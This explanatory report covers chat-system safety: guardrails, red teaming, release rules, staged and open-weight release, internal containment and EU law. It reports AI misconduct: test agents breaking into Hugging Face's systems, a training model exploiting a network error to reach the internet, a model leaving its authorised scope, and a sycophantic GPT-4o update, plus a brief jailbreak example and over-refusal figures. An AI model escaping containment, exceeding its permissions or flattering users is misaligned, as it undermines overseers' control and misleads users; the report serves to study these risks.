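# Releasing and running chat models safely: unsettled questions about release standards, continuous red teaming and layered guardrails

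## The parts of a chat system and the origins of its safety practices

A chat model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, is a language model that a developer has trained to hold open-ended conversations with people. The public usually uses such a model as part of a chat system, which also includes the model's instructions, its guardrails, the settings of the user's account, the logs and the human reviewers. A guardrail is a component outside the model's training that checks, blocks or changes inputs or outputs, such as a filter that withholds a reply containing instructions for a bomb.

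Chat system safety is the effort to keep chat systems from doing harm, which ranges from insulting a user or giving bad medical advice to helping someone break into a computer network. Developers work on it before release, when they test the model and decide who may use it, and for as long as the system stays in service. Researchers used many of the basic methods on experimental chatbots between 2020 and 2022. They had no agreed measure of how much safety is enough, and developers still don't have one.

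### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks how much alcohol is safe to drink while taking a strong painkiller.

The first part of a chat system is the user's account, whose settings determine which model and tools the user can reach and whether the operator may keep the conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a research chatbot that Meta opened on a public web page. The page admitted only adults in the United States who had accepted its terms, and a tick box let them keep a conversation out of the research data. Access to capabilities can also differ between accounts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios reported that the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions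 an option to switch off a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

The system next checks the message itself. A learned guardrail uses a trained model, usually a classifier that gives each text a harm score, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold set by the operator. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares a classifier to the system that labels email as spam. A rule-based guardrail follows conditions written by people, such as "if the message contains a phrase from this list, show the number of a crisis line". Businesses that build on someone else's model can add their own check. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests running a moderation check on every user's prompt before sending it to Claude. The painkiller question contains no abuse or criminal aim, so a filter for those would let it through. BlenderBot 3 also had explicit checks for self-harm and some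 medical topics, with fixed replies, and might have stopped the question at this stage.

The model then receives the message along with the earlier turns of the conversation and the operator's standing instructions. Trained refusals come from the developer, who has adjusted the model until it tends to decline certain requests. The instructions are plain text that the operator can rewrite in a minute. They might tell the model to give no dosages and to refer people to a pharmacist.

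An output check follows, because a harmless question can lead to a harmful answer. BlenderBot 3 used a classifier and a keyword list to check each draft reply before the user saw it, and replaced any draft they flagged with a change of subject.

After the user gets an answer, the operator may still review the stored conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists "offline detection", which can look for abuse after a conversation ends, as a layer behind the trained refusals and the classifiers. For its ASL-3 deployment standard, a tier of protections for its more capable models, Anthropic combined real-time classifiers with offline monitoring, access controls, payments to outsiders who report flaws, intelligence about attackers and a rapid-response procedure. Human review is the last step. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes reviewers who audit the automated systems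 and decide edge cases.

A trained refusal and a blocked reply can look identical to the user, but the developer corrects a bad refusal by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, and a bad block by changing a threshold or a list.

### Terms for attacks, errors and releases

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before they cause harm. A tester might claim to be a novelist whose plot needs a working poison. If the system supplies the recipe, the tester has found a jailbreak, which is an input or conversation that makes a chat system produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Continuous red teaming repeats such tests throughout the system's life, for instance after every change to a filter. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce a harmful output under a stated scoring rule, so 12 successes in 200 attempts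 is a rate of 6%. A multi-turn test scores behaviour over several exchanges, and would catch a system that refuses to give the recipe at first but supplies it at the fifth request.

The harm rate is the share of outputs or conversations that are harmful under a stated scoring rule and a stated mix of inputs. The same model can have very different harm rates on different mixes. When Shuster and colleagues tested the largest BlenderBot 3 model without its filters, automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages but 27.8% of its replies in a test with unsafe, adversarial messages.

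A guardrail can miss harmful messages or flag harmless ones. Imagine 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail catches 90 of the harmful ones and lets 10 through, a miss rate of 10%. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2%. More than two thirds of the 288 flagged messages are therefore harmless. For users, a false positive can mean over-refusal, where the system declines a request it should have answered, such as a nurse's question about a maximum dose. The model's own training can also cause over-refusal, so it can happen even when the guardrail has no false positives.

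The remaining terms concern the decision to release a system. A release norm is a rule or shared expectation about what a developer must show, do or disclose first, such as publishing its test results on launch day. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available to successively larger groups, with a decision at each step. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published one for Astra and amended it on 22 and 29 September, after the model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker of a homework helper might argue that the product is safe for teenagers because it answers only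 questions on school subjects, and support each step of the argument with tests.

### Why open-ended conversation is hard to make safe

Unlike a program that sells train tickets, which can turn away anything not about trains, a chat system has no fixed subject, and its operator does not choose who uses it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 5% to 30% of what users type to conversational systems is abusive. Other users are in a medical emergency or thinking of suicide, and some are children. The paper gives the example of a bot that read out a news story declaring Santa Claus dead, which could upset a child but would be unremarkable to an adult.

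Meaning also depends on what came before. "I agree with you!" is usually a friendly reply, but not after a hateful remark. Partly for this reason, Dinan and colleagues separated three kinds of failure. In the "instigator" effect, the system itself produces the harmful content, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 before the company shut it down. In the "yea-sayer" effect, also called the ELIZA effect after the early pattern-matching chatbot, the system agrees with a user's harmful statement or otherwise responds poorly to it. In the "impostor" effect, the system gives unsafe advice in a safety-critical situation. Their example resembles the painkiller question above. A person taking OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks were safe. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that drinking until ten was fine. The researchers who recorded the exchange judged that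 it could have ended in death.

Cleaner training data can reduce the first kind of failure but does much less for the other two. To avoid those, the system has to recognise what is happening in the conversation, which may not contain any offensive words.

Dinan and her co-authors called the notion of "safe" ill-defined, since it varies between cultures and people and shifts over time. Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a system's benefits justify its harms, and more testing does not settle that disagreement. They describe a hypothetical companion for lonely users. Recording intimate conversations would help its makers improve it but would reduce users' privacy. If the companion comforts millions and harms a handful, someone who adds up benefits may approve of it, while someone who starts from individual rights may not.

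### Origins in research chatbots, 2020 to 2022

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research compared training a chat model to be safe with adding a separate safety filter. They started from BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) that had been trained without safety measures. In the filtered version, a classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either one, the system suggested changing the subject to a harmless topic chosen at random. For the other version, the researchers ran a classifier over the training conversations, replaced the reply in each flagged example with a change of subject, and trained the model on the result, so that it needed no classifier when in use.

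To get a harder test, they paid crowdworkers to chat with various bots and goad them into unsafe replies. The workers produced 5,784 dialogues of 14 turns each. They drew more unsafe replies when instructed to ask open questions about sensitive subjects than when they followed their first instinct, which was to swear. They also succeeded more often late in a conversation, apparently because by then they had found the bot's weak spots. The team kept 180 dialogues for a final comparison in which each system replied to the same contexts and three people judged each reply.

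| System | Replies rated safe on the 180 adversarial dialogues | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, no safety measures | 55.0% | not reported |
| Best trained-in safety | 78.3% | 0.5% |
| Filter, standard classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filter, classifier trained on adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

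Training the model to be safe helped, but the filter helped more. When both methods used the standard classifier, the filter reached 87.2% and the safety-trained model 75.6%. With a second classifier, the gap was narrower, at 83.9% and 78.3%. Banning a list of offensive words as the model generated its reply did little, because the model could still write offensive replies using permitted words.

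The safest system still failed 3.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues asked whether such a rate was acceptable for deployment but did not answer. The rate is imprecise because it comes from only 180 dialogues, where it amounts to six replies, four fewer than the runner-up. The crowdworkers had aimed their attacks at six other versions of the bot, so an attacker who looked for the safest system's own weaknesses would probably succeed more often. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States. The topic filter also made the safest system change the subject in ordinary chat sixteen times as often as the runner-up.

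A separate filter has another weakness, which Xu's team pointed out: anyone who receives the model's files can simply remove it. How a developer releases a model is therefore a safety decision in its own right. Researchers had little guidance on it at the time, and the makers of Meena, a Google chatbot, had cited safety challenges as their reason for not offering a public demonstration. The 2021 paper by Dinan and colleagues proposed a framework in eight parts. Researchers should:

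- state the intended use
- identify the likely audience, including an unintended one
- envision the benefits and harms
- test for them
- consult people outside the team
- set policies on access and use
- tell users what they need to know
- collect complaints and use them to improve the model

The paper works through two cases, publishing a model's weights and running a small demonstration on a website. For the demonstration, it suggests a trial with people similar to the eventual users, password protection, a cap on the number of users, and a way to withdraw access if a new harm appears. This is guidance with no pass mark, so two teams could work through all eight parts in good faith and reach opposite decisions. Dinan and her colleagues also state that the accompanying tests can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that none remain.

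Shuster and colleagues applied the framework to BlenderBot 3 a year later. They chose a separate safety classifier over training the model itself to be safe because their evaluations had found the classifier safer and no less engaging. They published the two smaller models openly but offered the largest, with 175 billion parameters, to researchers on request, because they reasoned that the potential for misuse grows with size. The public website let people outside the field try the system and gathered conversations that could improve it. Users flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. This is weak evidence of a low harm rate, since users gave feedback of any kind on only about 7% of that model's messages. Shuster and colleagues also published conversations in which users had got past the filter.

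### The change in scale and capability by 2026

The BlenderBot 3 report drew on about 24,000 bot messages from a website for adults in one country. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra to four tiers of ChatGPT customers and to developers who build their own products on it. The possible harms have also grown. Xu's crowdworkers were trying to elicit an offensive sentence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI classes this ability as "Critical", and Astra is its first model at that level. The company deployed its first model at the lower "High" level in February, about seven months earlier. A failure rate of 3.4% would be more serious if each failure were a working attack on a hospital's network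 rather than an offensive sentence.

Anyone who offers such a system to the public has to decide when it is safe enough to release, and to whom. They also have to decide how testers should keep attacking it after release, as the system and its users change, and which guardrails to combine, since each one misses some harmful messages and blocks some harmless ones.

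## Setting the conditions for release

A developer needs a pass rule to decide whether a chat system is safe enough to release. The rule states in advance which results would allow the release and which would stop it. No outside body supplies one. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found no overarching standard for responsible release and no organisation that could set one. Governments have since added legal duties, but these leave much of the choice to the developer.

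Developers and researchers have proposed or used four kinds of rule:

- a fixed limit, under which the harm rate must stay below a stated figure
- a no-worse rule, under which the new model must do at least as well as the one it replaces
- an added-risk rule, under which the system must add little to what people can already do with other tools
- a safety case, under which the developer's argument for safety must stand up to scrutiny

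### Testing the four rules

Suppose a developer will release a system only if fewer than 0.1% of its conversations are harmful. The main advantage of this limit is that it doesn't change when a competitor releases something worse. But the developer has to specify which conversations to measure. The BlenderBot 3 tests showed that the rate of harmful conversations varies greatly with the mix of messages, so a developer who chooses the mix after seeing the results can get almost any system to pass.

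Under a single limit, a rude joke and a working cyberattack also each count as one harmful conversation. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm avoids this. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, describe a technique called "value dams and flows". Designers first rule out whatever even a small group of people strongly opposes, for instance with a threshold, and then look for what many people value. A developer using this technique might tolerate occasional rudeness but allow almost no sexual material involving children. The developer would also need a limit on over-refusal, because a system that refuses every question would meet every limit on harm. Confirming a very low harm rate takes a very large number of test conversations.

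OpenAI bases its fixed limits on what a model can do rather than how often it does harm. Under its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, it commits to not deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. What counts as sufficient is still a matter of judgment. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

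The no-worse rule is easier to apply. The developer can run both models on the same messages, and the old one has a record with real users. The weakness is that a rate says nothing about the amount of use:

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Harmful conversations per day | 20,000 | 38,000 |

The new model passes even though harmful conversations rise by 90%. Their number equals the harm rate multiplied by the number of conversations, so if use doubles, the rate must fall by half, to 1.0%, for the number of harmful conversations to stay the same.

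How bad the rise is depends on where the extra conversations came from. If users would otherwise have had them on a rival system with a harm rate of 3%, the two systems together would have produced 50,000 harmful conversations a day, and the switch prevents 12,000 of them. If the new users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, most of the extra 18,000 harmful conversations are new harm. A developer rarely knows which case applies, but it can at least forecast the total number of harmful conversations as well as the rate.

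Small losses can also add up. If the developer treats any increase below 0.1 percentage points as noise, ten releases could each add 0.09 points and all pass, taking the rate from 2.0% to 2.9%. Comparing each model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor would catch this.

The added-risk rule takes into account what already exists outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend it in *AI safety is not a model property* under the name "marginal risk", meaning the additional risk compared with existing models and non-AI technology. Under this rule, developers don't hold a chat model responsible for repeating what any search engine finds, and they take existing defences into account. Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers had earlier applied the rule to models whose weights anyone can download. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for security flaws and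 substantial for sexual images of people who had not consented.

Those findings go out of date quickly. The judgement on security flaws came two and a half years before OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in the same area. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. OpenAI tested whether a language model helped people find information about biological threats, compared with the internet alone. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this comparison was better than earlier ones but objected that getting information is the easy part. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and the skill to use them, and the study did not measure whether a model helps with those.

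Under this rule, an industry can reach a high level of risk through a series of small increases. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk already on the market, and the next developer's baseline includes that increase, the total rises by 63%. The Decoder reported a version of this rule in OpenAI's policy in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attaches conditions, including publicly acknowledging any such change, which at least makes each step visible.

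A safety case makes the developer spell out its reasoning. For an assessment that began in November 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research took on four claims about OpenAI's models, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
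- The models have not attempted it in use inside the company.
- Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

Once the claims are written down, an assessor can see how they depend on one another, which a table of test scores would not show. A company whose monitors miss subversion will record no attempts at it, so the claim about internal use provides little assurance if the claim about monitoring is false.

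Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case also doesn't define "acceptably safe", so its author has to take a fixed limit or a comparison from elsewhere. If the author is also the seller, good writing may hide flaws in the argument.

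### Naming the use and the users

A developer cannot apply any of the four rules without first saying what the system is for. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a malicious page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model drafting the email has no access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. It also cannot detect whether an essay question is someone's homework. They conclude that, with few exceptions, safety depends on the context of use, and that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model.

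They allow exceptions. A model should refuse in every setting to produce sexual material involving children, because that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Reproducing copyrighted text from memory is another exception. They also limit the argument mainly to misuse, and it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They agree that it makes sense to study the model itself when the concern is wrong legal or medical advice. Someone who asks about alcohol and painkillers has no hidden purpose, and the model has most of what it needs to answer well.

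By this argument, approval for release should cover a whole chat system and a stated group of users. Passing tests as a homework helper for teenagers is little evidence that the same model is safe with a web browser and a company's customer database. Bergman and colleagues recommend that researchers keep checking whether the intended use has changed. They also want developers to consider language and culture. For example, "please" makes an English request polite, but some Arabic speakers might find it awkward between close friends.

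They also propose treating safety as resilience rather than "the absence of risk". By resilience they mean the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. A system that fails in 1.2% of conversations, but whose operator reads complaints within the hour and can correct the fault the same day, may well do less harm over a month than a system that fails in 1.0% and has no complaints channel. The system without the channel would still look better against a fixed limit.

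Resilience works for harms that an operator can notice and repair. It does little for someone who follows fatal medical advice on the day a system is released, and operators can use it as an excuse to release systems with known faults. OpenAI's critics made that complaint in 2026 about the company's "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear.

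### Deciding who can stop a release

Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews two documents. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes them as a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how the company has verified them. The group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. Under this procedure, the people with the most safety expertise can advise against a release but cannot block it.

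It matters who judges a model's risks. Bergman and colleagues cite studies in which risk estimates varied between groups, with white men often giving unusually low ones. Panel members drawn from one part of one company may all overlook the same risks.

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when testers have doubts but no power to act on them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts.

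OpenAI trusted the figures over the testers and released the update on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later said the launch had been the wrong call. It promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the figures look good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its tests, give more weight to testers' hands-on impressions, offer some users an early trial and announce even small updates.

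The update had passed a no-worse comparison, and users in the trial liked it. But whether people like a reply is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Three years earlier, Bergman and colleagues had imagined a companion chatbot that failed in this way, by always telling people what they most wanted to hear.

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model leaves its scope if, for instance, someone asks it to check one website for security flaws and it starts probing another. Every sentence it writes while doing so may be harmless, so a harm rate calculated from the text of its replies could miss the problem.

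OpenAI weighed the evidence differently in the two decisions, which were seventeen months apart, but it would be rash to credit the 2025 reforms for the change. A model that exceeds its permissions while using computers poses very different risks from a flattering chatbot. OpenAI had also had several public incidents with its agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

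### Forms of access

A developer that has decided to release a model still has to choose how people will reach it. Solaiman arranged the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. One of her six levels, staged release, concerns timing and can lead to any of the others except full closure. The other five differ in how much control the developer gives up:

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control |
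|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See selected examples, if anything | Everything |
| Hosted, such as a chat website | Send messages and read replies | Guardrails, logs, accounts, withdrawal |
| Programming interface | Build products on the model and sometimes adapt it | The same, plus limits on the rate of use |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Licence terms and, at first, who receives it |
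| Fully open | The same, with the training data and code | Licence terms |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hosting also lets the operator review hundreds of messages from one account, which together reveal far more about the user's purpose than any single message does. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, however, developers had published little reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked.

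### When the developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer log use, check accounts or apply its filters when others run the model. Users can also alter the model to weaken its trained refusals. The developer can take down its own copy and publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

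Restricting downloads to approved people only partly controls who gets a model's weights. Solaiman notes that researchers may share weights with colleagues whom the developer never approved. In 2022 Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

There are good reasons to publish the weights anyway. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and closed access leaves those companies to decide what the models will and won't do for people all over the world. Outside researchers who have the weights can examine a model far more closely than they could through a chat window. They can check a developer's claims, or find that a model serves speakers of some languages badly. Bergman and colleagues value open release because it lets researchers reproduce and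 build on each other's work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if most defences against misuse have to be outside the model in any case, the difference in safety between open and closed release may be small, and people should compare the two separately for each kind of misuse.

Their argument is strongest where outside defences are good, as with spam filters. It is weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, because the owners need time to fix the flaws and an attacker with a private copy of the model can exploit them in the meantime.

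For an open release, then, the developer has to apply its pass rule to the model that a determined attacker could make from the weights. OpenAI tried this before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers made a version as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. It did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level. Compared with other models that anyone could already download, it extended what was possible in biology only slightly, if at all.

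This combined a fixed limit with an added-risk rule and applied both to the right object. The result depends on how well the researchers brought out the model's abilities, and it covers only two kinds of harm, leaving out bad advice to someone in distress. People may also find better ways to adapt the model later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw it. Even so, OpenAI gave outsiders far more to assess than Meta did in 2025. Meta said it had tested its downloadable Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results.

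### Stages and conditions for withdrawal

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 became the standard example of a staged release. The company published four versions of increasing size over nine months and studied possible misuse with outside partners between releases. Later developers have more often kept the same model and given more users access to it over time.

A stage is useful if the developer can learn something from it before the next one begins. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 will probably not appear in the first thousand conversations. Detecting harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, takes time as well as many users. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The few days that OpenAI planned between the first stages of GPT-6 Astra's release might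 be long enough to reveal a crude fault or an overloaded filter, but they are too short for that kind of research.

So a developer should decide what question each stage of a release is meant to answer. A company that opens a health assistant to 500 nurses might ask how often they correct the doses it suggests, and decide beforehand that more than two serious errors will stop the expansion. Bergman and colleagues add that staged release works best when users have ample opportunity to report problems throughout.

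The plan should also set out from the start the conditions for withdrawing a model. Bergman and colleagues count both the discovery of a new harm and abuse by particular users as grounds for revoking access. A developer that defines these conditions only after launch will do so under pressure from customers who rely on the product. To be able to withdraw a model, the developer also needs to keep the previous version ready for use. Developers can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to finish the hosted stages before publishing the weights.

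### Reviews before anyone outside has access

By 2026 the most capable models could cause harm before their release. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since begun making part of its safety decision earlier in a model's development. In September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

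OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and release to the public. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the measures in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

During research the company keeps the model contained. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on a sandbox alone (a sealed environment where a model can act without affecting anything outside). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. One of the earlier barriers had failed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a Control Room that can stop further model output from research work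 within 35 seconds of an order. This control is built into the systems that run the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own.

Once OpenAI starts using a model internally, employees can connect it to the wider internet, their messages and OpenAI's code. Containment becomes looser, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, the safeguards around it and live monitoring to detect attempts to get round restrictions and sensitive data being sent to places OpenAI has not authorised. At the public stage, OpenAI has to protect against misuse by a very large number of strangers as well as misbehaviour by the model.

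OpenAI acknowledges that the process slows its releases. The sequence of stages makes sense, since each gives the model more freedom and should demand stronger evidence. But the account comes from the company, and outsiders cannot learn from a list of safeguards what result at one stage would keep a model from the next. The 35-second stop also starts with an order, so it limits the damage only after a person or a monitor notices a problem.

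### Promises that depend on competitors

A company may set strict conditions and then find that a rival has not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

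One can defend the change as realistic. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the public ends up using systems from less careful developers, and the careful one loses its influence over the field. But the old pledge mattered most in a close race, which is now when it no longer holds. If several companies adopt the same exception, each can cite the others as its reason to continue, and nobody stops. The public can learn that this is happening from outside reports on risk, but the reports don't prevent it.

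OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, in a post of 30 November reported by Anews in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common yardstick. They cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's own pause in September as a reason for shared standards. Such a rule would apply before a developer builds a more powerful system, well ahead of any decision to release it. If rivals accepted the rule, developers could no longer use less careful competitors as an excuse.

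### Reports that do not explain their conclusions

Developers usually justify a release in a system card, but many cards have listed test results without explaining why those results imply that the model is safe. In 2025 OpenAI published results from four biological tests of o3. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI judged it to be close to but below the High level, without stating what score would have put it over the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant.

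The scores depend on how hard the testers try. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for a model on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic obtained 0.21 from one of its Claude models, while METR, an independent evaluator, had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures are not directly comparable. A reader who sees only the lower score, without the method, can easily underestimate the model.

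David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

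Robinson criticised the way of working behind the reports more than their contents. In an interview that WBOI published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that iterative deployment had "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots", but argued that systems that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. He gave the example of an airport, where one tired mechanic's mistake does not bring down a plane. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* (2026), he also wrote that relying on iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release. He knew of no colleague at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of aircraft or nuclear reactors.

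An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model's escape from its network restrictions on 20 September counts against the claim that the company keeps capabilities within what it can safely manage.

Individual employees' replies, which Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter thezvi, were less uniform. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment as a massive success, and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage,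 who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from use what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with faults the developer already knows about, because that speeds up the release without teaching anyone much.

Brundage's distinction sets a practical limit on the 2022 idea of resilience. An unforeseen fault that causes minor, reversible harm may be acceptable in exchange for learning how people use a system. With GPT-4o, however, the testers' unease gave the company a warning before launch, which it could have investigated without involving the public.

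OpenAI has also responded to its critics by agreeing to outside assessments, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro, 2026) reported that their access can include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

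Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a deletion affects its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of firms but noted that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, which these terms do not provide. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they bear only indirectly on whether the public should get a model.

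## What laws and technical standards require

OpenAI agreed to let Apollo examine its models, but a growing number of laws apply to developers whether they agree or not. Laws on the most capable models address catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and mostly require a developer to choose its own safety criteria, write them down and follow them. Other laws address everyday harm, such as a chatbot that poses as a person or encourages suicide. Much of what an ordinary chat product does falls under neither kind of law, and courts deal with any harm after it happens.

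### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which it calls providers, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, although the Commission is reviewing that figure. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The article does not set a minimum number of attacks or an acceptable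 success rate.

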